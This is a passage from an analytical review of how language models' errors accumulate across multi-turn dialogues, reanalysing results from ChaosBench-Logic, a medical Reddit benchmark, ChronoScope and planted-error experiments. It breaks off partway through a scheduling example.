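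The project's documentation, *ChaosBench-Logic Ontology* (Thomas, 2025), gives the labels for several systems. The table shows the labels for the Lorenz equations and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which describes a randomly fluctuating quantity that keeps drifting back towards an average.

| Property | Meaning | Lorenz | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | Deterministic, but unpredictable in the long run | Yes | No |
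| Deterministic | The present state fixes every later state | Yes | No |
| Positive Lyapunov exponent | Nearby paths separate exponentially, on average | Yes | No |
| Sensitive | Tiny differences at the start become large | Yes | No |
| Strange attractor | Long-run motion stays on a fractal shape | Yes | No |
| Pointwise unpredictable | Nobody can forecast the exact state far ahead | Yes | No |
| Statistically predictable | Long-run averages and distributions are predictable | Yes | No |
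| Quasi-periodic | Almost repeats, but never exactly | No | No |
| Random | The equations contain noise | No | Yes |
| Fixed-point attractor | Settles into a single state | No | No |
| Periodic | Repeats exactly | No | No |

Thomas connects the properties with 13 one-way rules. According to the documentation, which Thomas has since extended for a second version of the benchmark, answering that a system is chaotic determines the answers for nine of the other ten properties. A chaotic system must be deterministic, sensitive, pointwise unpredictable and statistically predictable, and must have a positive Lyapunov exponent. It can't be random, periodic or quasi-periodic, or settle into a fixed point. The rules don't determine whether it has a strange attractor, because some chaotic systems don't have one.

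The rules apply in only one direction, so calling a system deterministic excludes only the claim that it is random. But because every chaotic system is deterministic, a model that denies that a system is deterministic must, to be consistent, also deny that it is chaotic.

The 621 questions fall into seven categories, including chains of implications, comparisons between systems, counterfactual questions, questions that test for common misconceptions, and dialogues. The dialogues have three to six turns and mix direct questions with questions whose answers follow from the rules. Thomas ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, so a second run should give nearly the same answers.

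### Detecting a contradiction

The benchmark's evaluation program converts each answer into a claim about one property and checks the claims against the rules. If a model answers yes when asked whether a system is chaotic and no when asked whether it is deterministic, the program records a violation of the rule that chaos implies determinism. The documentation distinguishes this from answering both yes and no to the same question. Both are contradictions, but a program could not detect the first without the rules.

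The program identifies the property in a question by looking for keywords, which may cause false alarms. For example, it maps the phrase "point-wise predictable" to the opposite property, "pointwise unpredictable". If a model correctly answers that the Lorenz system is not point-wise predictable, the program needs to reverse the answer as well. Otherwise, it will record that the model denied unpredictability and report a false contradiction with "chaotic".

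Thomas defined a measure of contradiction but reported no counts. Many of the failed dialogues probably do contain contradictions, because almost any single mistake about a chaotic system conflicts with the answer "chaotic". That wouldn't show that the models' beliefs shift during a conversation, though. Suppose someone puts the 11 questions about the Lorenz system to a model in 11 separate chats, and each answer has an independent 94% chance of being right. The model correctly answers "chaotic" and gets at least one of the nine dependent properties wrong with probability

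$$0.94 \times (1 - 0.94^9) \approx 0.40$$

At least 40% of such sets would therefore contain a contradiction, even though the model answered each question separately. To show that conversation makes models less consistent, a researcher would have to compare how often answers contradict each other in a dialogue with how often they do when the same questions are asked separately.

### The scores

Thomas tested all four models with direct questions, and also asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to reason step by step before answering. The first two columns of numbers below are Thomas's results, and the others are calculated from them.

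| Model | Questions right | Dialogues right | Implied count out of 49 | 95% interval for dialogues | Dialogues right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 69.4% | 34 | 55–80% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.6% | 67.3% | 33 | 53–79% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% | 71.4% | 35 | 58–82% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 91.6% | 75.5% | 37 | 62–85% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 88.2% | 53.1% | 26 | 39–66% | 57.4% |
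| LLaMA-3 70B, step by step | 89.5% | 65.3% | 32 | 51–77% | 61.2% |

These models were old when the paper appeared in January 2026. GPT-4 had been out for nearly three years, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA-3 dated from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. The second version of the benchmark covers newer models but has no dialogues, so we can't infer from the scores how current models would do on this test.

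The count of 49 dialogues is an inference, because Thomas doesn't give the number. If the dialogue turns are among the 621 questions, there can be at most 207 dialogues, since each has at least three turns. The only totals up to 207 that reproduce all six percentages to one decimal place are 49, 98, 147 and 196. With 98 dialogues, all six counts of correct dialogues would have to be even, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. The larger totals would require even less likely coincidences, so 49 is by far the most likely.

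With so few dialogues, the ranking of the models means very little. LLaMA-3, in first place, got only four more dialogues right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in last. The evidence for LLaMA-3 would be strongest if it got every dialogue right that Claude did, plus four more. Even then, if two equally good models disagreed on four dialogues, the same model would be right on all four one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land on the same side.

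The test still has some value for anyone who wants an error-free conversation. Even at the top of its interval, LLaMA-3 fails 15% of dialogues, so all four models clearly made mistakes in a substantial share of them, whatever the cause.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

Thomas compares the scores with what independent errors would produce. At 92% accuracy, independent errors would leave 61% of six-turn dialogues ($0.92^6$) and 78% of three-turn dialogues ($0.92^3$) fully correct. All four models' scores on direct questions fall between those two values. Thomas nevertheless treats the gap between question scores and dialogue scores as a sign of weak global consistency.

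The last column of the table shows how many dialogues each model would be expected to get correct if its errors were independent across turns. The predictions assume equal numbers of dialogues with three, four, five and six turns, and use each model's accuracy on all questions as its accuracy at each turn. All six predictions are within four dialogues of the result, and chance alone gives a score on 49 dialogues a standard deviation of about three. Across the six tests, the models got 197 dialogues correct, compared with a predicted 195.

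This comparison is only rough, because the questions in the dialogues are not the same mix as the whole benchmark. For LLaMA-3 there is a better one. Thomas reports that it answered 93.9% of turns correctly within the dialogues. At an average length of 4.5 turns, independent errors would give

$$0.939^{4.5} \approx 0.75$$

and the equal mix of lengths gives 75.5%, the same as the observed score. The exact match is partly luck, since the real mix of lengths may differ. If all the dialogues had four turns, independence would predict 38 correct dialogues instead of 37, and if all had five, it would predict 36.

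Thomas also states that errors cluster within dialogues, but publishes no test of this. Clustering raises dialogue accuracy, so it can't explain the low dialogue scores, and LLaMA-3's results show no sign of it. LLaMA-3 got about 13 of about 220 turns wrong (49 dialogues averaging 4.5 turns) and failed 12 dialogues, so nearly all the failed dialogues must have contained just one error. If the errors had fallen in as few dialogues as possible, only three would have failed.

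Errors could still cluster weakly within dialogues. With a correlation of 0.2 between turns in the same dialogue, LLaMA-3 would get about 40 dialogues right on average, three more than it did. A much smaller correlation would change the result by only one dialogue, which a test of this size can't detect. Thomas doesn't report the other models' accuracy within the dialogues, so the same check isn't possible for them. Publishing the number of errors in each dialogue would show whether errors cluster in this data set. If they are independent, the way to raise dialogue scores is to make the model more accurate on single questions.

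### Different questions behind the two scores

GPT-4 answered the most questions correctly but came third of four in the dialogues, while LLaMA-3 tied for last on questions and came first in the dialogues. LLaMA-3 got 93.9% of the dialogue questions right, against 91.6% on the benchmark as a whole, so its higher rank in the dialogues doesn't show that accuracy and consistency are separate skills.

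GPT-4, by contrast, was probably less accurate in the dialogues than overall. It failed 15 dialogues, each with at least one wrong turn. If there were 220 turns, its accuracy in the dialogues was at most 93.2%, below its overall 94.0%. If its errors were independent, a per-turn accuracy of about 92.1% would produce its dialogue score. Over 220 turns, a difference of two points from its overall accuracy could easily be chance. The two models' rankings may therefore have reversed because the dialogue questions suited LLaMA-3 slightly better, or because of chance in a few dialogues.

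Using the overall score would also have given the wrong idea about clustering. LLaMA-3's accuracy within the dialogues was 93.9%, which predicts 37 correct dialogues if errors are independent, and it got 37. Its overall score of 91.6% predicts only 33, which could have made its errors appear to cluster in the same dialogues.

Overall accuracy also depends on how many questions have the answer "yes". A program that always answered "no" would get 10 of the 11 properties of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process right, or 91%, about the same as the models' scores on the full benchmark. It would get only 4 of 11 right for the Lorenz equations. Thomas (2026), in *ChaosBench-Logic v2*, warns that plain accuracy can hide a model's tendency to favour one answer, and reports scores that correct for it.

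Every model scored 0% on what Thomas calls compositional items. If these are yes/no questions like the others, random guessing would get about half of them right. Either there are very few such questions, or most models share the same misconception, or the answer key or the scoring is wrong. There can't be many, because GPT-4 got only about 37 of all 621 questions wrong. Without looking at the questions, it would be premature to conclude from these scores that models can't combine several facts.

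### Reasoning step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, lowered scores in this experiment, although it usually helps with logic and arithmetic. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.2% on questions and from 69.4% to 53.1% on dialogues. LLaMA-3's fell from 91.6% to 89.5% on questions and from 75.5% to 65.3% on dialogues.

GPT-4's wrong answers on single questions roughly doubled, from 37 to 73, an increase too large to be chance. LLaMA-3 gave about 13 more wrong answers than before, which could be chance, because the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 20 answers either way if the two runs are treated as separate samples.

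Thomas suggests two reasons why writing out the reasoning might hurt. A model can add assumptions it wasn't given, such as treating "random-looking" as "random", and it can apply a rule backwards, inferring chaos from a property that chaos implies. Both mistakes are plausible on these questions, but confirming the explanation would require sorting the wrong answers by type and checking whether these two mistakes became more common when models wrote out their reasoning.

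Another possibility is that some responses contained no usable answer. In a small follow-up with the second version of the benchmark, Thomas asked LLaMA 3.1-8B to reason step by step about 135 of the hardest questions. In 123 cases it wrote out reasoning but never gave a final "true" or "false". A drop in score from missing answers would be unrelated to the model's beliefs, though GPT-4 is far more capable and may not have had this problem.

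With step-by-step reasoning, dialogue scores fell further than question scores, which would happen even if the models' errors were independent from turn to turn. Thomas infers from the larger drop that step-by-step reasoning especially harms the stability of the models' beliefs over several turns. If errors were independent, GPT-4's dialogue accuracy should have fallen by 18 points, based on its single-question scores, and it fell by 16. LLaMA-3's should have fallen by about 7 points and fell by 10. Across both models, that amounts to a predicted loss of about 12 correct dialogues and an observed loss of 13.

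The fall in the dialogue scores may be due to chance. GPT-4 got eight fewer dialogues right with step-by-step reasoning, but Thomas reports only the totals, not how many dialogues went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If eight became wrong and none were corrected, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in 128. If 13 became wrong and five were corrected, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. LLaMA-3 got five fewer dialogues right, which misses the usual 5% threshold even if none were corrected, since the probability is then one in 16. The safest conclusion is that step-by-step prompting made GPT-4 less accurate on these questions, with no evidence of an additional effect on conversation.

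### Earlier turns and questionable labels

Thomas does not state whether the prompt at each turn included the earlier questions and the model's answers. If it didn't, the "dialogues" were groups of related questions asked separately, and the experiment provides no evidence about how a conversation affects a model. If it did, the model could have kept to its previous answers or corrected them. An early mistake could also have led to a later one, although LLaMA-3's failed dialogues had too few errors for this to have happened often.

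The experiment would have been more informative if Thomas had run the same questions both ways. The difference in accuracy would then have shown the effect of the conversation, with the subject, the rules and the number of turns held constant.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The documentation defines a system as statistically predictable if its averages and distributions stay predictable over long times, even though individual paths do not. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process fits that description because its long-run distribution is a normal curve whose mean and variance follow from the equation, yet the label is "no". The label for "pointwise unpredictable" is also "no", although noise makes the exact state impossible to forecast. A model could therefore lose points on both questions for defensible answers.

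The same definition also conflicts with the label for the quasi-periodic circle map, a simple model of rotation. The map is labeled "no" for "statistically predictable", but the documentation gives quasi-periodic motion as an example of a system whose averages over time equal its averages over all states, and it lists that property as a mark of statistical predictability.

As a related limitation, Thomas acknowledges that every named system has one standard set of labels even though its behaviour can depend on its parameters. The labels for the Lorenz equations assume that the parameter $\rho$, which measures how strongly heat drives the flow, is 28. At 10, the same equations settle into a steady state. A model could therefore reasonably answer "not necessarily" when asked whether the Lorenz system is chaotic, but the format only accepts yes or no.

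It is unknown how many of the failed dialogues involve a disputed label. Each model had only 12 to 16 failures on direct questions, so someone could check them all in an afternoon. Three bad labels in three different dialogues would change a model's score by six points, almost as much as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the four models.

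## Do errors cluster, and does one mistake cause the next?

After a model answers a patient's question incorrectly, it gets the next one wrong about 40% of the time, well above its usual error rate. One explanation is that some conversations are hard throughout, perhaps because the patient has a rare disease. Another is that the wrong answer stays in the context and misleads the model. Both can be true, and error rates alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

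### Two causes with identical results

Imagine 100 two-turn dialogues, half of them easy and half hard. The model never makes a mistake in the easy ones. In the hard ones it gets each answer wrong 40% of the time, and a wrong first answer has no effect on the second. On average, the results are:

| First answer | Second answer | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
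| Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

The after-wrong error rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and the after-correct error rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%.

Now imagine that all 100 dialogues are equally hard. The model gets the first answer wrong 20% of the time. After a right answer, it has a 15% chance of getting the second wrong, and a mistake raises that chance to 40%. The table comes out the same, although here the first mistake does make a second more likely.

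An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by changing the first answer before the model sees the second question.

| Change to the first answer | Second-turn errors if difficulty is the cause | Second-turn errors if mistakes cause mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Correct it wherever it is wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Make it wrong in every dialogue | 20 | 40 |

Correcting the first answers has a small overall effect because 80 of the 100 were already right. Among the 20 dialogues that began with a mistake, the correction would cut second-turn errors from eight to three, so it is useful to look at those dialogues separately.

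The difference matters to users because asking again in a new chat should help if an earlier error in the context caused the later one, but not if the question is simply hard.

Longer dialogues give some evidence about whether one mistake causes the next, even without an intervention. In the example with easy and hard dialogues, a single error proves that the dialogue is hard, so the risk stays at 40% even if the next answer is right. If only the previous answer mattered, the risk would return to 15%. But a mistake remains in the context and might cause another error several turns later, which would also keep the risk high.

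### Clustering in medical conversations

Thomas's 49 dialogues were too few to show whether errors cluster, but a larger data set shows clearly that they do. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They tested five models on 238 conversations containing 948 questions. Each model received the patient's messages one at a time, along with its own earlier answers. GPT-4o compared every answer with the physician's and marked it correct (100), partly correct (50) or wrong (0).

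| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong after a wrong answer (95% interval) | Wrong after a fully correct answer | Consistency score (95% interval) | Conversations with both a fully correct and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3% | 38.6% (27.1–50.0) | 6.3% | 51.5 (47.7–55.3) | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 35.1% (24.7–46.8) | 8.3% | 60.5 (56.7–64.3) | 9.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2% | 40.7% (31.9–50.4) | 15.6% | 45.2 (41.0–49.4) | 27.7% |
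| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5% | 44.1% (36.0–52.2) | 13.3% | 57.1 (53.2–61.1) | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.7% | 40.9% (32.6–49.2) | 22.0% | 63.9 (60.1–67.4) | 8.0% |

The models' error rates after a wrong answer are all similar, and their intervals overlap. The ratio of that rate to the error rate after a fully correct answer varies much more, from 1.9 for Llama to 6.1 for GPT-5, because GPT-5 so rarely follows a fully correct answer with an error.

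These ratios leave out every turn that follows a partly correct answer, and nearly half of GPT-5's answers were partly correct. With those turns included, GPT-5's ratio is an estimated 3.6. Its error rate after a wrong answer almost certainly comes from 27 errors after 70 wrong answers, because the rate and both ends of its interval are multiples of one seventieth. GPT-5 gave 107 wrong answers in all. If about 12 of them came at the first turn, which fits Munnangi and Savage's finding that wrong answers became roughly three times as common by the third turn, then about 68 came after an answer that was at least partly correct. There were 640 such answers, so the error rate after them was about 11%, compared with about 39% after a wrong answer.

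A similar estimate for Llama gives 22%, which matches the published error rate after a correct answer but is much more reliable. Llama gave only 59 fully correct answers, so the published rate is based on very few cases. For all five models, the error rate is about 19 to 28 percentage points higher after a wrong answer than after any other answer. Errors also cluster because later turns have more of them, but for GPT-5 that alone would give an error rate of only about 15% after a wrong answer.

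The consistency score measures how much the quality of a model's answers varies within a conversation. Munnangi and Savage average the gap between the model's best and worst answers in each conversation and subtract the result from 100. GPT-5's best answers average 87.6 and its worst 39.1, a gap of 48.5, so it scores 51.5. Llama has the highest consistency score but the lowest average quality, and a model that was wrong every time would score 100. The score also doesn't measure contradictions, since an answer can drop from fully to partly correct just by omitting a warning.

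Some of the clustering may come from the answer key. If a physician takes an unusual view of a case, a model that disagrees can lose points at every turn of that conversation. Those errors would look the same as errors caused by a hard conversation. Correcting the model's earlier answers wouldn't help unless the model then adopted the physician's view.

### Replacing the model's answers with a physician's

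Munnangi and Savage also ran the intervention, giving each model the same follow-up questions but replacing its earlier answers with the physicians'. If a model's earlier mistakes were causing later ones, this reference context should raise its scores.

| Model | Score at first turn | Score at third turn, own answers | Score at third turn, physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
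| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did significantly worse with the physicians' answers. Only Claude Haiku did significantly better (p = 0.024). Gemini also improved, but that could be chance (p = 0.36). These tests cover all follow-up turns combined, while the table's scores are for the third turn only.

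Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder, and that a model's own flawed answers are not the main reason its scores fall. The second conclusion is probably right for GPT-5, and a separate calculation supports it. Even if wrong answers caused the whole 28-point increase in GPT-5's error rate after a mistake, correcting them would prevent only about 20 errors (28% of 70) in 710 follow-up turns. Turning 20 wrong answers into partly or fully correct ones would raise the average score by 1.4 to 2.8 points, a small part of the 16 points GPT-5 lost between the first and third turns. Partly correct answers could mislead a model too, so the true effect might be somewhat larger.

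The same calculation shows why the experiment can't rule out that one mistake causes the next. A benefit of two or three points is easy to miss if the physicians' answers also affect the score in some other way, and they very likely do. Munnangi and Savage attribute 156% of GPT-5's drop to the difficulty of the questions, and a share above 100% is only possible if the new context itself lowered the score.

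Length is the most likely reason. The physicians' answers average 62 words, against 386 for GPT-5. A model that sees short replies presented as its own may start to write short replies, which are more likely to omit a warning or recommendation that the judge checks for. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that work with video and sound, supports this. When it replaced models' earlier replies with correct ones, the models quickly adopted the briefer format of the reference answers, and the gains were not always obvious.

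Another difference has the opposite effect, because the patients wrote their follow-up questions in reply to the physician. If the physician suggested two drugs and the patient asks about the second, a model given its own earlier answer instead may be unable to identify which drug the patient means. The physicians' answers remove this problem, so they should have helped even if no model's earlier mistakes had caused later ones.

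The judge adds further uncertainty. Its prompt contained the patient's question, the physician's answer and the model's answer, but no earlier turns, so it had to interpret follow-up questions without their context. GPT-4o also judged its own answers.

Breaking the results down by whether the previous answer was correct would be more informative than the averages. If GPT-5 improved in the 70 cases where its previous answer had been wrong and got worse in the other 640, the average could fall even though earlier mistakes were causing later ones.

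### Questions about a past year

Models do clearly better on ChronoScope when they see correct answers, unlike on the medical test. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) presents this benchmark. It contains 1.47 million chains of questions, which a program generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The first question in a chain names a year, and later ones often leave it out. For example, a question about the British prime minister in 2012 might be followed by one about the deputy prime minister "at that time". The first turn doesn't count toward the score because it tests only whether the model knows the fact.

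The models answered in a reference context, in an own-answer context, and with only the current question. The table shows three of the nine models.

| Model | Context | Turns right | Whole chains right | Present-day answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reference | 44.1% | 6.1% | 16.3% |
| | Own answers | 29.4% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| | None | 19.2% | 1.2% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reference | 38.4% | 4.5% | 19.7% |
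| | Own answers | 22.5% | 1.3% | 25.4% |
| | None | 14.1% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Reference | 30.6% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| | Own answers | 18.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| | None | 12.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The last column shows how often a model gave an answer that is true today but was false in the year in question, such as naming the current holder of an office. It counts only turns where the correct answer for that year differs from today's. Atri and colleagues call this "drift", but it is closer to a lost commitment, because the model ignores the year set earlier in the conversation rather than changing an earlier answer. They suggest that a model's strong memory of present-day facts outweighs a year mentioned only in an earlier turn.

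That explanation fits the commercial models, which made this mistake more often when they had less context, but not the open-weight models. Atri and colleagues call substituting present-day facts the dominant error, but Qwen did this on fewer than 1% of eligible turns when its own answers were in the context. Even GPT-4, which got about 71% of all turns wrong, did it on only 21.5% of eligible turns, so most of its errors were probably of other kinds.

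All nine models answered more turns correctly when the context contained correct answers to earlier turns instead of the models' own. A wrong answer can therefore lead to another, but this may simply be because the later question refers back to the earlier answer. If one question asks who ran a company and the next asks what "they" did, a model that names the wrong person can describe accurately what that person did and still be marked wrong.

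Correct answers can also reveal later ones. One chain asks where a researcher worked in 2011 and then in 2013, and the answer is the University of Miami both times. In the reference context, the model only has to repeat the earlier answer.

The answer key contains errors. One chain asks which party a man belonged to in 2022 and gives the Nazi Party, which the Allies abolished in 1945. The program allows a fact to have no end date, so it can treat an old party membership as permanent. Such errors make the models look worse than they are, but they can also make the reference context look better. For example, the next question in that chain asks about another man's party, and the expected answer is again the Nazi Party.

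### Do ChronoScope's numbers agree with each other?

GPT-4's scores fit independent errors well. With 44.1% of turns right, independent errors would give a chain score of 6.1% if each chain has about 3.4 scored turns. With 29.4% of turns right and the same number of scored turns, they would give 1.5%, exactly what GPT-4 scored with its own answers in the context. The fall in per-turn accuracy is therefore enough to explain the fall in chain score from 6.1% to 1.5%. If mistakes had caused more mistakes, errors should have clustered more in the own-answer context, and the chain score there should have been higher than independence predicts.

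ChronoScope's chains are too short to show whether errors cluster. They average 2.27 turns, and the first isn't scored. About 85% have exactly two turns and therefore only one scored turn, so their chain accuracy must equal their per-turn accuracy. When working from its own earlier answers, GPT-4 got the last turn right in 35.2% of two-turn chains. If 85% of the tested chains had two turns, those alone would contribute about 30 percentage points to its overall chain accuracy.

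Atri and colleagues sampled chains by type and length, so the tested chains may have been longer than average. For a chain score of 1.5%, at most about 4% of them could have had two turns. But GPT-4's accuracy on the last turn averaged 35.3% over all chains, which is possible only if nearly all of them had two turns, because its accuracy was 35.2% for chains of two turns, 32.1% for three, 28.1% for four and 12.1% for five. The 1.5% chain score and the 35.3% average therefore can't both be right for chains of two to five turns.

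Other tables conflict as well:

- In the reference context, Qwen-2.5-7B gets the last turn of two-turn chains right 48.1% of the time in one table and 19% in another.
- A breakdown by position in the chain, also for the reference context, has no accuracy above 16.4%. The lowest overall accuracy of any model in that context is 23.4%.
- On a smaller set of 10,000 chains, Qwen got 25.0% of turns and 19.3% of chains right, while GPT-4 got 43.8% of turns but only 5.9% of chains. Such a large reversal is hard to explain if both models answered the same chains under the same scoring.

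The advantage of correct context is more trustworthy than the chain scores, because it appears in every model and GPT-4's results on the smaller set are almost the same. We can't tell from the chain scores whether errors cluster until Atri and colleagues explain how many turns each score covers.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether one mistake makes the next more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and most of the models they tested almost always got the first turn right. Yet by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in their main test, had made a mistake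 in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues scored only the change from one total to the next, because a wrong total would normally make every later total wrong. If the correct total is 50 and the model has 40, adding 7 to get 47 counts as right. An error that follows another error is therefore a new mistake.

An experiment in Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows how much this choice matters. Qwen3-8B processed and numbered a series of records, making no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The after-wrong error rate is 100% if its answers are scored against the true count, but zero under the scoring of Sinha and colleagues, because the model added one correctly every time.

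When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. So a wrong value can persist because nothing in the conversation corrects it, even if the first mistake doesn't make new ones more likely.

Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history lead to new mistakes. They filled the history with invented answers, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so a long context does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers. Shared difficulty can't explain this further drop, because the experimenters chose where the errors went.

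Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct, but got worse as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model continues the pattern in the conversation, so mostly wrong answers tend to be followed by more wrong answers.

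*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that in tasks where a model must track a changing state, an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next.

### Do reasoning models escape?

In the running-total task, Qwen3 models that could think before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the answers in the history was wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they were presumably adding up the numbers afresh, which is possible because the user's messages name every word.

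Telling a model to check its work was less effective. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total before each update, the Gemma3 models did better in the early turns, but the extra text soon filled their context and accuracy fell sharply. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this helps only if the model doesn't need the older ones.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning models are vulnerable when the mistake concerns the problem they are trying to solve. They gave 11 reasoning models a hard problem and a wrong solution to it, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. They chose problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time. The table averages the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems (60 problems in total), weighting each set equally.

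| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Qwen3 models therefore resisted wrong totals but not wrong solutions. A wrong solution offers a complete line of reasoning that the model can follow, while a wrong total from 50 turns ago doesn't suggest an answer to the next sum. Cheng and colleagues measured this in the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Models wrote solutions that were closer in structure to a wrong attempt when they had seen that attempt first. Accuracy still fell on most tasks when models were told that the earlier solution was wrong.

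The strongest models lost only two or three points, so the problem may shrink as models improve. But the wrong solutions came from three open-weight models, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were never tested on their own mistakes, which might be harder for them to detect.

A model can repeat a wrong answer that it would have been unlikely to give on its own. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after a conversation that already contained wrong answers. The experimenters picked those answers at random, but the models often repeated them and became more likely to do so as the number of mistaken turns grew.

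### Taking away the model's own words

Experiments with planted errors show what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for examples in real chats. In one, a user asked for code that groups data using a method called UMAP, and later wanted to use t-SNE instead. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting that only suited UMAP. Without the earlier answer in its context, it wrote correct code.

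A language-model judge found such carry-over in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 answers, or 14.3%. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and asked for a new answer. The judge found no carry-over in the new answers.

The result shows that length alone isn't the cause, but it is weaker than it looks because removing the earlier answers leaves nothing to carry over. Some of the cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, and Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The judge looked only for carry-over, so the new answers could have been worse in other ways.

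Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured whether a model's final answer was better without its earlier replies in the conversation. They took conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece and replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which are much newer than most models in the other experiments. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

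That average combines larger effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require function calls and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Some of those failures would have turned into successes on a second attempt anyway. Li and colleagues checked this with 40 conversations by Qwen3-14B, having the model continue from both edited and unedited histories. Changing a single earlier reply raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the unedited history did, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 such edits, 57 helped, 35 did harm and 127 made no difference. A model's earlier words therefore affect its later answers, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes, because removing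 those words deletes what was right along with what was wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments expose models to very different numbers of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues could make all the earlier answers wrong, over as many as 99 turns. In the medical conversations, only about a tenth of GPT-5's earlier answers were wrong, so correcting them could not have changed its average score much. A mistake can seriously damage the conversation it occurs in but have little effect on a model's average score.

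The tasks also differ in how much a later answer depends on an earlier one. ChronoScope's questions often refer back to a previous answer, so a wrong name can make the next answer wrong even if the model reasons correctly. The scoring in the running-total experiment removes this dependence. Medical follow-ups fall in between, since a patient may ask about the earlier advice or bring up a new symptom.

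Replacing an answer changes more than its correctness. Physicians' replies are short, ChronoScope's correct answers can reveal the next one, and replacing an answer with "Acknowledged" removes useful work from the context. Each of these changes can raise or lower a score by several points. They could therefore explain why correct context helped all nine models in ChronoScope but hurt three of the five in the medical test, even if one mistake was equally likely to cause the next in both.

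To measure how much one mistake raises the chance of another in medical conversations, an experimenter could take a model's wrong answers and correct only the errors, keeping each answer's length and style. The patient's next question would have to make sense after either the original or the corrected answer. The model would then answer that question several times after each version, so that chance improvements affect both equally. Munnangi and Savage already have 70 wrong answers from GPT-5, which would be enough to detect an effect as large as the 28-point gap, but not one of only a few points.

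## What kind of failure breaks a dialogue, and can a logic checker repair it?

Suppose an assistant has to schedule four talks, one a day from Monday to Thursday. The user adds a constraint at each turn, and the assistant replies with a complete schedule.

| Turn | New constraint | Schedule, Monday to Thursday | Can all constraints so far hold together? | Does the schedule obey them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
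| 1 | Bob can't speak on Tuesday | Bob, Ana, Chen, Dev | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Ana speaks before Chen | Bob, Ana, Chen, Dev | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Dev speaks on Monday | Dev, Ana, Chen, Bob | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Chen speaks on Thursday | Dev, Bob, Ana, Chen | Yes | No |

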